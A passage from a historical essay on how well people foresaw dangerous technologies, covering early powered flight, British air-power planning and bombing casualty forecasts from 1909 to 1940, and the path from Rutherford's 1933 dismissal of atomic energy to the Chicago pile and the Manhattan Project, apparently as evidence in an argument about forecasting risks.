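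Langley's failures were poor evidence that flight was far off. The machine never settled into flight, so neither trial tested whether its wings and engine could carry a man. The trials did show that plenty of power was not enough. Langley's team blamed the launching gear, while later engineers have put much of the blame on a weak frame, the problem Newcomb had warned of in enlarging a small machine. The pilot, Charles Manly, had no experience of gliding.

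The Wrights also failed on 14 December, six days after Langley's last failure. Wilbur let the nose rise too far after take-off, and the machine stalled and came down after three and a half seconds, breaking a skid. A reporter who watched could have written much the same story as the ones about Langley. Orville Wright points out in his 1913 account, *How We Made The First Flight*, that this trial did not show whether the motor was strong enough, because the machine landed well below its starting point.

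After repairs, they made four flights on 17 December from level ground, into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour. Renstrom lists them as follows.

| Flight | Pilot | Time | Distance over the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Orville | 12 seconds | 120 feet |
| Second | Wilbur | about 12 seconds | about 175 feet |
| Third | Orville | 15 seconds | just over 200 feet |
| Fourth | Wilbur | 59 seconds | 852 feet |

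These ground distances understate how far the machine flew through the air, because it was flying into a headwind. Orville Wright estimated that the first flight would have covered 540 feet in calm air, and the fourth covered more than half a mile through the air. The machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, and its motor gave about 12 horsepower after the first minute of running. In his telegram home, Orville gave the average airspeed as 31 miles an hour. At that speed, the lift equation requires a lift coefficient of about 0.6, which is ordinary for a curved wing.

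### Who could have known better in 1902

By the end of October 1902 the Wrights had enough data from their glider to estimate roughly how powerful an engine they would need. Their shallowest recorded glide descended at 5 degrees. In a steady glide the ratio of drag to lift equals the tangent of that angle, so drag was about 9% of weight. At that ratio, the 550-pound powered machine they first planned would need about 48 pounds of thrust. Producing that thrust at 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second, takes just under 4 horsepower of useful power. If the propeller wasted half the power it received, the engine would have to supply nearly 8.

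This is only a rough check, because wind blowing up the slope can make a glide look better than it is and a powered machine has extra drag. The Wrights worked from their wind-tunnel tables instead, but arrived at almost the same figure. When they returned to Dayton, they asked manufacturers for an 8-horsepower motor weighing no more than 200 pounds. One company offered a 135-pound motor with that rating, but the brothers did not believe the rating. They built their own motor and had a first version on the test block six weeks after starting the design.

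The Wright brothers had fairly little power to spare. When the engineer Octave Chanute visited their camp in November 1903, he told them that machinery usually lost about 20% of its power in transmission. They had allowed for 5%, and a 20% loss would have used up more than their whole surplus. They hung bags of sand from one of the drive chains to measure the friction and found a loss of 5%, as they had assumed. A somewhat heavier engine or a worse propeller would have kept the machine on the ground, and an onlooker could not have told from that failure how close it had come to flying.

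In 1902 only a few people had the right measurements, among them the Wrights and Chanute, who received their wind-tunnel data in January and watched some of their glides in October. Chanute seems to have drawn the right conclusion. According to Wilbur, he told the brothers in June 1903 that he was giving up his own gliding experiments because their system would probably succeed first.

Newcomb had none of this when he wrote in September 1901, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to predict the 1903 flight. But he could have known that his insect limit was wrong. Langley's power figures had been in print for ten years, and a model about as heavy as a condor had flown more than half a mile five years earlier. He could also have known that an aeroplane with a stopped engine need not fall "like a wounded bird", as he put it, because Lilienthal had spent years gliding with no engine.

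The newspaper had less excuse in October 1903. Chanute had described the Wrights' gliders to a Paris audience in April and published scale drawings in August, when a Chicago engineering journal also printed Wilbur's lecture on the 1902 glides. Still, an editor would have had trouble singling out the Wrights' work, because inventors had been announcing flying machines that did not fly for a century. Even Chanute's multiple-winged glider had failed in tests beside the Wrights' in 1902. The best clue was that the Wrights had calculated their glider's performance before flying it, but only a reader of the technical reports would have noticed.

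The first flights did not convince most outsiders. By 1905 the brothers had stayed up for 38 minutes, as The Wright Company later advertised. They then stopped flying until May 1908 while they looked for buyers, and Wilbur wrote to Chanute in December 1907 that they feared no serious competition "until after we show our machine". A few people knew more, including an officer the British government sent to Dayton in 1904. *Scientific American* said only in May 1908 that the brothers' ability to fly was no longer in doubt. Wilbur began flying in public near Le Mans that August, and on the last day of the year he covered 124.7 kilometres in two hours and twenty minutes. Anyone who relied on a public demonstration would have learned of powered flight more than four years after it was achieved.

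## Present use and later use: aircraft as weapons, 1909 to 1940

After Wilbur Wright's public flights of 1908, nobody could reasonably doubt that aeroplanes worked, but it was still unclear whether they could do harm. A machine that carried two people at a few hundred feet in good weather was nearly useless as a bomber. Soldiers and ministers now had to judge how far aeroplanes were from being able to find an army or bomb a city.

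Some officials considered only the aircraft that already existed. *Military Aviation in Britain pre 1909* quotes the Admiralty's 1907 reply to an offer from the Wrights, which said that aeroplanes would "not be of any practical use to the Naval service". Colonel John Capper, who was about to take charge of the Army's Balloon Factory, also considered later machines. In a 1906 lecture, he forecast that within a few years small, fast aeroplanes would range over long distances and be difficult to hit.

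### The inquiry of January 1909

The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on military planning, set up a sub-committee on aerial navigation in 1908, according to the Fleet Air Arm Officers' Association's *On this day 7 May 1909* (2013). The sub-committee's secret report of 28 January 1909 was more careful than the Admiralty's letter. The members saw no serious danger to Britain by land at the time, but thought it "improvident and possibly dangerous" to assume that rapid progress would bring no risks later. They judged only a large-scale invasion by airship to be many years away.

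The members accepted premise 1 but declined to infer premise 2 from it. Their advice on aeroplanes was harder to reconcile with that caution. They recommended £35,000 for a rigid airship for the Navy and £10,000 for the Army's navigable balloons, but told the Army's balloon establishments to stop experimenting with aeroplanes and use private enterprise instead.

The two inventors whose work they stopped, Samuel Cody and J. W. Dunne of the Balloon Factory, had spent only about £2,500 between them. Cody's machine had flown some 1,400 feet in October 1908 before crashing. The RAF Museum's *Heavier-than-air flying*, which treats the £2,500 as a budget that the committee cut, attributes the decision to doubt that aeroplanes had a future. The government gave a different reason in public. In March a minister told the House of Lords that private inventors had facilities which the War Office's own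 staff lacked, and would probably make faster progress (Hansard, 1909).

Both reasons may have mattered. *The Mystery of Lord Haldane and Early British Military Aviation* (1979) cites the inquiry's proceedings as evidence of General Nicholson's bitter opposition to aviation. It also mentions soldiers who expected the pilot of a Wright machine to tire too soon or to be too busy flying to observe the ground. The second worry was already out of date. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu pointed out in the March debate that Wright had flown fifty miles with a passenger, who could have observed the ground.

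The committee had good grounds for preferring airships on present performance. A Zeppelin had covered 360 miles in 1908 and could carry a useful load of explosives. Aeroplanes were held back by the weight of engines relative to their power, but Montagu said this had fallen sharply. The best available machinery had weighed ten and a half pounds per horsepower about twenty years earlier, and engines now weighed less than three and a half. He complained that one school of thought in the War Office still believed there was "plenty of time".

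### Haldane's speech

The government had softened its policy by the summer. In May the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, made the War Office responsible for investigating and providing aeroplanes (Hansard, 1909) and appointed a scientific Advisory Committee under the physicist Lord Rayleigh. On 2 August, eight days after Louis Blériot flew across the Channel, the War Secretary, Richard Haldane, defended the government's approach in the House of Commons.

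Haldane described the defects of existing aeroplanes in Hansard (1909). He said they flew too low to scout safely, and the pilot, on a seat like a bicycle's, might have a battalion of marksmen beneath him. At greater heights, mist might hide the ground. Taking off and landing were difficult, and pilots needed far better control. Haldane said the Army would "not be one bit further on" if it had 200 of the best aeroplanes then available.

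He nonetheless thought aeroplanes would in all probability achieve great results "at some time hereafter", and he told critics who feared rapid progress abroad that there was "abundance of time if we use it". His reasons were that nobody could keep the design of a flying machine secret for long, and that Britain had also started behind in submarines but now led the world in them.

Haldane announced that Britain would spend about £78,000 on aeronautics for defence that year, mostly on airships, up from £5,270 the year before. He compared this with £47,000 in France and about £107,000 in Germany. The comparison made Britain's spending look respectable, but the foreign figures were for the previous year.

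The speech was accurate about 1909. The best aeroplanes of that summer were obsolete within about three years, and an army that had bought 200 of them would have had to replace them all. The research was also worth paying for. By the start of the war, work at the National Physical Laboratory and the Army's factory had led to an aeroplane that righted itself when the pilot let go of the controls.

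The remark about 200 aeroplanes applies less well to people than to machines. Arthur Lee, who chaired a parliamentary committee on aerial defence, replied that inventions might be common property but training was not, and that it took a very long time to make an airman. Even after the 200 aeroplanes became obsolete, the pilots and mechanics trained on them would have kept their skills. Haldane counted only the time needed to copy a design, which is one part of the preparation time and perhaps the shortest.

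Lee also saw the problem with the submarine comparison, and said that some day "war might come before we caught up". Britain had caught up in submarines during peacetime, so its ability to do so did not show that being behind was safe. Haldane's "abundance of time" was a guess, because he gave no estimate of how long catching up would take or how soon he might need the aeroplanes.

The guess turned out to be fairly good for scouting. The Army formed an Air Battalion in February 1911. In February 1912 a secret inquiry under Haldane himself approved detailed plans, reprinted in *Birth of British Military Aviation*, for a flying corps with seven aeroplane squadrons. Britain entered the war on 4 August 1914, five years and two days after the speech, and its airmen were scouting for the Army within weeks. But if the Agadir crisis of 1911 had led to war, they would have gone to war in a battalion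 only a few months old.

One piece of evidence suggests that Haldane's department was less open-minded than his speech. In a 1939 memoir, the aircraft maker A. V. Roe recalled that Haldane's deputy, J. E. B. Seely, had told manufacturers that aeroplanes would be of no possible use in war. But Roe was writing long afterwards and had a commercial interest in aircraft, and Seely signed the 1912 report.

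### From the first bombs to the raids on London

Most of the defects Haldane identified did not last long. By the end of 1910 pilots had flown above 10,000 feet, and French aeroplanes had reported troop movements in that autumn's manoeuvres. A year later France had about 200 military aeroplanes.

Bombing took longer to matter. The first bombing from an aeroplane in war came 27 months after Haldane's speech, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. On 1 November 1911, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti threw four small bombs by hand at enemy camps near Tripoli, in what is now Libya. The raid did little damage, so someone who judged the danger of bombing by that damage would have seen little reason to worry.

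Less than six years later, on 13 June 1917, German Gotha bombers attacked London in daylight, killing 162 people and injuring 432. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) counts 52 aeroplane raids on Britain in the twelve months from May 1917, with 836 people killed and 1,982 wounded. Air attacks killed 1,413 people in Britain during the whole war, and airship raids caused most of the remaining deaths. Haldane's advisers had ranked the aeroplane far below the airship for practical purposes in 1909, but aeroplanes killed more people in Britain during the war than airships did.

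In the 1909 debate the MP Alfred Mond had said that nobody need consider such raids, because civilised nations did not drop explosives on houses and killing civilians would not end a war. Nations did bomb houses, though he was right that killing civilians would not end that war. Another member, who had followed aviation for ten years, expected airships to bypass fleets and armies and attack the enemy's capital. He had no more evidence about bombing than Mond did, but he asked what an enemy would do with a better machine.

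### Fifty casualties per ton

After the war British planners made the opposite mistake. Their main evidence was eighteen aeroplane raids on London, in which about 128 aircraft had reached the capital. In 1924 the Air Staff, the Royal Air Force's senior planners, concluded that each ton of bombs dropped on a densely populated area would cause fifty casualties, a third of them deaths. *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), part of the official history of the Second World War, describes how other departments kept using the figure after most of their senior officials had forgotten where it came from.

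British estimates of the bomb tonnage in an attack kept rising. In 1924 the Air Staff allowed for 100 tons on the first day and less after that. The estimate rose to 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937, with a possible 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. Officials multiplied each new tonnage by the same figure of fifty casualties per ton. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that an attack lasting sixty days might kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000.

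Titmuss's footnotes to *The Expected Consequences*, his chapter on these forecasts, show how little evidence supported the multiplier. The Air Staff divided the 1,088 casualties from sixteen night raids by an estimated 21 tons of bombs to get 52 casualties per ton. The official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5, which gives a ratio nearer 45. The casualties also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Excluding them and using the higher tonnage lowers the ratio to 38.

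Choosing which raids to count made an even larger difference.

| Raids | Casualties per ton of bombs |
|---|---|
| London, two day raids, 1917 | 121 |
| London, sixteen night raids, 1917–18 | 52 |
| All of Britain, 1914–18 | 16 |
| Barcelona, March 1938 | about 72 |
| Barcelona, nearly the whole civil war | 17 |
| Large British cities, night raids, 1940–41 | 15 to 20 |

The Home Office's air raid department adopted the figure of 72 from Barcelona in late 1938. It received the lower figure about six months later, and Titmuss could not establish whether all the planners saw it. The worst raids attract the most reports, so forecasts based on reports tend to start too high. The British average for 1914–18 is close to the result for cities in 1940–41 partly by luck, since the earlier figure includes bombs that fell on open country.

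Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* gives about 60,000 civilians killed, 86,000 seriously injured and 149,000 slightly injured over the whole Second World War, from roughly 71,000 metric tons of bombs, or about four casualties per ton nationwide. At fifty casualties per ton, the 1937 forecast of 1.8 million casualties implies only 36,000 tons. The Germans eventually dropped nearly twice that, so the forecast was wrong about the pace of the attack and the harm from each ton.

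The planners greatly overestimated how quickly bombers would become so destructive. In 1939 the Air Ministry thought close to 10,000 tons of bombs might fall on London in a fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on it in the entire war. *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on the history blog Airminded, calculates from official pre-war assumptions that the expected attack would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41. But the planners were right about what bombers could become. According to Hansard (1948), the RAF dropped 5,500 tons on Germany in its heaviest night of bombing, while the Luftwaffe dropped 1,200 tons on Britain in its heaviest.

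Some of the shortfall in casualties was due to the planners' own measures, because evacuation and shelters saved lives. Casualty rates fell steeply even a few miles from the centre of London. The switch to night raids explains less than it might seem to, because the Air Staff had already based its multiplier on night raids. Titmuss thought technical explanations alone could not account for so wide a gap, and also blamed uncritical use of old evidence and an exaggerated idea of German strength.

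The false alarm did harm that is hard to measure. The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939, and its estimates of the hospital beds needed ranged from one million to 2.8 million. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler, which suggests that the forecasts influenced diplomacy too. The forecasts also drew attention away from homelessness, which was more common than death. The bombs drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed, and the scale of this surprised the authorities.

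### Why early harm was a poor guide

Haldane's colleagues and the interwar planners both judged how dangerous aircraft would become by the harm they had already done. In 1909 aircraft had done none, which encouraged people to think they had time. By 1924 they had done a good deal in a few raids on an unprepared city, and the planners assumed that raids hundreds of times heavier would do harm at the same rate.

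The harm from bombing is the tonnage dropped multiplied by the casualties per ton. Tonnage depends on the number of aircraft and their payload and range, all of which people can measure before any bombing starts. Casualties per ton depend on aim, buildings, shelters and how many people have left, so they change as the people under attack respond. Even under the attack the planners feared, casualties per ton could not have stayed constant for long, because each day of bombing would have left fewer people in London.

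The planners had reason to consider the worst, since deciding how many ambulances to buy means planning for more than the average raid. But Titmuss observes in *The Expected Attack* that officials sometimes came to treat statements of possibility as statements of fact, and a single figure of fifty made that mistake easy. A range of 16 to 121 would have shown them how little they knew. They could also have narrowed the range by testing bombs on buildings, but for years the government would not pay for the research.

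## Thresholds and missing discoveries: the nuclear chain reaction

Aircraft became dangerous gradually, so planners had some harm to measure, even if they measured it badly. With the nuclear chain reaction, there was no early harm to measure. Nobody produced a chain reaction until December 1942, and 32 months later the United States used it to destroy two Japanese cities. This is a hard case for premise 2 because, for most of the preceding decade, even the best physicists did not know whether a chain reaction was possible.

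### What Rutherford called moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another in a speech to the British Association in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, records his warning that hopes of getting power from such work were "the merest moonshine". *The Times* printed a fuller version of his remarks the next day, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). He said that a proton might release much more energy than it carried, but that on average nobody could expect to obtain energy "in this way".

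His reason was the energy needed to accelerate the protons. At the same meeting John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that gave each proton up to 700,000 electronvolts. When such a proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 million electronvolts, or 24 times the energy given to the proton. To break even, one proton in 24 would have to split a nucleus.

Almost none of the protons fired at a target split a nucleus. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* puts the width of a nucleus at about a ten-thousandth of the width of its atom, so it covers only about a hundred-millionth of the atom's cross-section. The nucleus also repels the proton, since both have a positive charge, and most protons lose their energy to electrons in the target before they reach a nucleus. If one proton in a million split a nucleus, which is a generous assumption, the machine's operators would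 get back 24 units of energy for every million they put in. Backreaction compares this way of producing energy to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator.

Rutherford's argument was sound for the method he was discussing, much as Newcomb's case against flight was sound for a machine that could not increase its speed. Rutherford assumed that every particle would have to be supplied from outside the reaction. Newspapers left out the qualification that his argument applied to a particular method. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) ran the news under the words "A theory exploded" and reported that experiments had shown the whole hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine.

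In a 2011 paper that Backreaction quotes, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to delay a dreadful weapon for as long as possible. There is good evidence that he took the possibility seriously. During the First World War he remarked that a pound of radium held as much energy as 100 million pounds of coal, and that he was not eager for anyone to learn to release it quickly while people still fought wars. According to Science News, by the 1930s he knew that a plentiful supply of neutrons would release the energy, but he knew of no such supply.

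Jenkin's claim that Rutherford was hiding something is harder to establish. The reason Rutherford gave in Leicester was correct, and he would have given it whether or not he had anything to hide. In the same talk he recommended the neutron to a hall full of physicists as a powerful tool for research, which would have been odd if he wanted to keep them away from it.

### A chain reaction without an element

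Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that year, read the *Times* report in London. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way round Rutherford's difficulty. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, and so on.

Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. That alone would not have been enough, because in 1933 physicists made neutrons by firing other particles at beryllium, and each neutron took a great many of those particles. In Szilard's scheme, the experimenter supplies only the first neutron and the reaction produces the rest. Eighty doublings would turn one neutron into about a million billion billion.

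Szilard tried to interest industry. His correspondence with the British General Electric Company (1934) shows how far his thinking was from that of its engineers. In March 1934 he wrote to its head, Sir Hugo Hirst, that physicists had conclusive arguments against new sources of energy at present, but that they might "miss the point".

That summer the firm's laboratories considered a more modest proposal from Szilard, to make radioactive substances for medicine by bombarding other elements with neutrons. They calculated that ten trillion starting particles would yield at most one useful particle, and turned the proposal down. Szilard replied that they were wrong by a factor of at least ten million. He explained that he had kept to this smaller topic because he wanted to make only statements he could support from published experiments, which he did not have for a chain reaction.

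Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and asked for it to be kept secret. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds a good idea mixed with several bad ones in the patent. In Szilard's main example, carbon absorbs two neutrons stuck together and emits a single neutron, then beryllium absorbs that neutron and emits another pair. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the chain could not grow, and nobody had shown that such pairs existed. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and emit two separate ones. That chain would grow, but the reaction uses energy instead of releasing it. An early version of the application mentioned uranium and thorium because they are radioactive, but Szilard removed that passage.

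Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time, and he is probably right, because Szilard had described what a suitable element would do but had no evidence that one existed. But the lack of a known element was only weak evidence that none existed, because nobody had searched systematically. Szilard wanted to carry out such a search, but Hargittai reports in *Leo Szilard* that he could not get the money.

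Uranium was a suitable element, and physicists had been splitting it since 1934 without realising. That year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. The German chemist Otto Hahn identified the splitting, now called fission, in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the idea was simple in retrospect, but the world's physicists and chemists had missed it for four years.

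Someone looking for signs of an atomic bomb in November 1938 would have found hardly more than in 1934, although the bomb was four years closer. Waiting for a die to show a one is similar, because the number of failed rolls doesn't indicate how soon the one will come. But experimenters had already produced fission and misunderstood the result, so a record of failed experiments can include a success that nobody recognized.

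In the six years before Hahn's discovery, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the discovery, in early 1939, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the American Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi all thought of it independently within about a week.

### Forecasts from 1939 and 1940

Fermi had moved to New York by then, and Szilard urged him to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi thought the worry was premature. The best-known account of his view comes from Szilard's reminiscences, published posthumously in 1968. Szilard recalled Fermi saying there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and so made a chain reaction possible. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

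One man recalled this conversation long afterwards, but his account fits other evidence. Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* records the historian's view that Fermi was among several brilliant scientists who, in 1939, still thought fission bombs too speculative to worry about much.

By "remote" Fermi meant that a chain reaction was improbable, not that it was decades away. He was mainly unsure how many neutrons a fission releases, which several laboratories measured within weeks. Joliot-Curie's group published a figure of 3.5 in April 1939. The correct average is about 2.5, but either number leaves neutrons to spare, since a chain reaction needs only one neutron from each fission to cause another. A single experiment can turn a 10% chance into a near certainty, whereas a measured shortfall usually takes years to close.

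On 5 August 1939, Winston Churchill, then out of office, wrote to the Air Secretary, Kingsley Wood, because he feared that Germany might bluff about a terrible new explosive. In the letter, which he later printed in his war memoirs, he said there was no danger that fission would produce anything usable on a large scale "for several years". The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima six years and a day later.

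Churchill's date was more accurate than some of his reasons. He was broadly right that only a minor constituent of uranium was effective and that extracting it would take many years. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which fissions easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and so very hard to separate from it. But Churchill also expected the uranium to blow itself apart with a mild detonation, perhaps no stronger than ordinary explosives. That is true of a bomb that relies on slow neutrons, because heat drives the uranium apart before much of it has split, but not of one that relies on fast neutrons. According to Ord, American researchers overlooked the fast-neutron possibility for two years.

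"Several years" was also less comforting than it sounds. The American programme delivered a bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission. If a country's only protection was a bomb of its own, preparing would take about as long as the threat would take to arrive, so the country could not safely wait.

In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out what fast neutrons would do in a lump of pure uranium-235, which nobody had ever made. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) suggested about one kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb. Its opening page, which Ptak (2008) reproduces, compares the energy of the explosion to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite.

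Frisch and Peierls estimated that each neutron would cause a fission after 2.6 billionths of a second, releasing two new neutrons. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so splitting them all would take about 81 doublings, or a fifth of a millionth of a second. After 71 doublings, less than a thousandth of the atoms would have split, so nearly all the energy would come in the last ten, within about 26 billionths of a second. Real bombs split only part of their uranium, but this speed allows them to release a great deal of energy before they fly apart.

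Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235, which is roughly 50 kilograms for a bare sphere. But an aeroplane can carry 50 kilograms and a very large factory can produce it, while earlier estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tons. Their calculation made a bomb seem much closer, although no experiment had yet produced a chain reaction of any kind.

### The multiplication factor

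Whether a chain reaction can sustain itself depends on the multiplication factor, k. The physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, published in August 1945, was the American government's official account of the bomb project. It defines k as the number of new neutrons that fission produces for each free neutron present at the start. If 100 neutrons produce 105, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows; if they produce 99, k is 0.99 and it dies out.

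When k is below 1, each starting neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total, including the first neutron, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

This total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. At k = 1 the reaction just sustains itself, and above 1 it grows until something stops it.

Even a thousandfold multiplication yields almost no power. If a laboratory source emits ten million neutrons a second into a pile of uranium with k = 0.999, the pile produces about ten billion neutrons a second from roughly four billion fissions. At about 200 million electronvolts per fission, that is about an eighth of a watt. Someone who judged progress by useful power would have seen essentially none at either k = 0.5 or k = 0.999.

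Physicists could measure k well before they could start a chain reaction. In the summer of 1941 Fermi's group at Columbia University built a graphite cube about eight feet on each side, with about seven tons of uranium oxide spaced evenly through it. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain intermediate speeds, and spacing out the uranium let more neutrons pass through those speeds while still in the graphite.

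The group put a neutron source near the bottom and counted neutrons at different points in the structure. The count fell exponentially with distance from the source, and they could use the rate of decline to calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same design. Smyth gives the results for successive materials, and the last figure here comes from the Smyth appendix on the Chicago pile.

| When | Uranium used | k for an infinitely large pile | Neutrons per starting neutron |
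|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial oxide, 2–5% impurities | 0.87 | about 8 |
| May 1942 | Purer oxide, under 1% impurities | 0.98 | 50 |
| July 1942 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 | no limit |
| Late 1942 | Uranium metal | 1.07 | no limit |

In autumn 1941, k was 13% below 1. Everyone involved agreed that purer materials and better layouts would raise it, but Smyth reports that nobody could be certain it would pass 1. Their forecasts were still much better than guesses, because they knew which impurities were absorbing neutrons and could ask manufacturers to remove them. In early 1942 the graphite makers produced a grade that absorbed about 20% fewer neutrons than the usual one, and that summer a chemical works in St. Louis began delivering 30 tons of purified oxide a month.

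A real pile loses neutrons through its sides, so its k is lower than that of an infinite pile, and its builders must make it large enough to compensate. EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction* reports thirty preliminary piles before the full-sized one, which Fermi's group assembled in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They counted neutrons as the pile grew. The count rises in proportion to 1/(1 − k), so its reciprocal falls towards zero as k approaches 1. The group could therefore use readings taken during assembly to predict when the pile would sustain a chain reaction. It did so at a smaller size than they had planned for.

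Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* reports that the finished pile ran for 28 minutes on 2 December 1942, with a k of about 1.0006 and a power of half a watt. At that value of k, the number of neutrons takes more than a thousand generations to double. About 1% of the neutrons from fission emerge late, by a hundredth of a second or more, which slowed the growth enough for the operators to control it. Ten days later they raised the power to 200 watts, enough for a few light bulbs.

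A measured k is a good guide only to the design it was measured on. British and German physicists both got a wrong result for graphite, possibly because their samples were impure, and gave up on it. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans never found the mistake and depended on heavy water, which was scarce. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite. They correctly calculated that such a mixture would not work with natural uranium, but took this to mean that no natural-uranium reactor with graphite would work. Ord reports that they thought of the spaced arrangement almost immediately after spies told them in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium. All three groups were experts who had measured or calculated a shortfall, and all three overestimated the difficulty.

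### What stood between the reactor and the bomb

The Chicago pile could not explode like a bomb, and Smyth says that large-scale plutonium production and a working bomb were "still far from attained" at the end of 1942. Ord sets out the remaining work in a diagram that distinguishes necessary steps from alternatives, of which one is enough. At the top level are three requirements: the basic concepts of fission and the chain reaction, a major political commitment, and either a uranium-235 bomb or a plutonium bomb.

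For the uranium bomb, somebody had to think of using fast neutrons, obtain natural uranium, separate out the uranium-235 and build a gun-like device that fired one piece of it into another. Several methods could separate the uranium-235, including centrifuges, magnets and diffusion through porous barriers. For the plutonium bomb, somebody had to realise that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into plutonium, then build the reactor with either graphite or heavy water, extract the plutonium chemically and design a bomb that crushed it inwards.

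An obstacle on one route to a technology is weaker evidence that the technology is distant when there are other routes. If two routes each have an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%, compared with 25% if both are necessary. Many scientists doubted that anyone could separate uranium isotopes on the scale a bomb would need, and in 1939 this was a reasonable basis for thinking a bomb was distant. That basis became weaker in May 1940, when American physicists worked out that plutonium should also work. Plutonium offered a route that Churchill's letter had not allowed for, since chemists can separate it from uranium without separating isotopes.

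Both the American and the Soviet wartime projects gave up on centrifuges, which later proved about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. The engineers who made them work after the war used existing techniques, so the wartime failure showed little about whether centrifuges could work. The failure did not stop the American project, because the Americans were pursuing the other methods at the same time.

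The diagram also makes the route look more certain than it was. The Americans began work on plutonium before they knew that a gun-like device would be too slow for it. Reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that sets off the chain reaction early, so the pieces have to come together much faster. By luck, the Americans had already considered crushing the plutonium with shaped explosive charges, but this was extremely difficult to do. Ord suggests that they might have abandoned plutonium if they had known about the problem earlier. A well-informed observer in 1942 could have overlooked this obstacle and expected the plutonium bomb too soon.

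The speed of the remaining steps depended on money, though money could not replace scientific insight. The American programme spent $15 million in the three years before full commitment, from late 1939 to September 1942, and about $1.8 billion in the next three years, more than a hundred times as much. A trend fitted to the early years would have been useless for predicting the programme's pace after September 1942.

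Britain had a large part in the change. The British committee that followed up the Frisch–Peierls memorandum concluded that a bomb was feasible. It sent its report to the United States, where the head of the uranium committee filed it away. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied and persuaded leading American scientists to press for a full programme.

The total cost was enormous for a scientific project but equal to only about nine days of American war spending, by Ord's estimate. About 60% went to the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mainly for separating uranium isotopes, and about 20% to the reactors and plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Scientific research, including the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs, took about 8%. By 1942 most of the remaining work was construction, which a government could speed up by spending more.

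Forecasting had also become easier. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, expected bomb production to start around the end of 1944 or early 1945 and to cost $400 million. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, and the project cost about $2 billion. Wellerstein told Grace that the good timing was something of a coincidence, because the project did not go quite as Bush had planned. Still, Bush's forecast of the date, made about two years ahead, was off by only about half a year, and nobody could have made such a forecast before the discovery of fission.

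### Secrecy and warning

Outsiders had a good public warning in 1939. Szilard had asked physicists in several countries not to publish on chain reactions, and British, American and Danish scientists agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused. His group's papers in March and April showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. In May, Adler and von Halban (1939) wrote in *Nature* that a self-perpetuating chain now seemed possible and that a system rich in uranium might explode. *The New York Times* had already published an article on the possibility of large fission explosions.

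That warning included no date, and little evidence of progress became public afterward. American journals began withholding sensitive papers in 1940, partly because of Szilard's campaign. The withheld work included Fermi's measurements on graphite, the material that the Germans wrongly rejected.

Katja Grace examined the effects of this secrecy in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions that Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, but that his later efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

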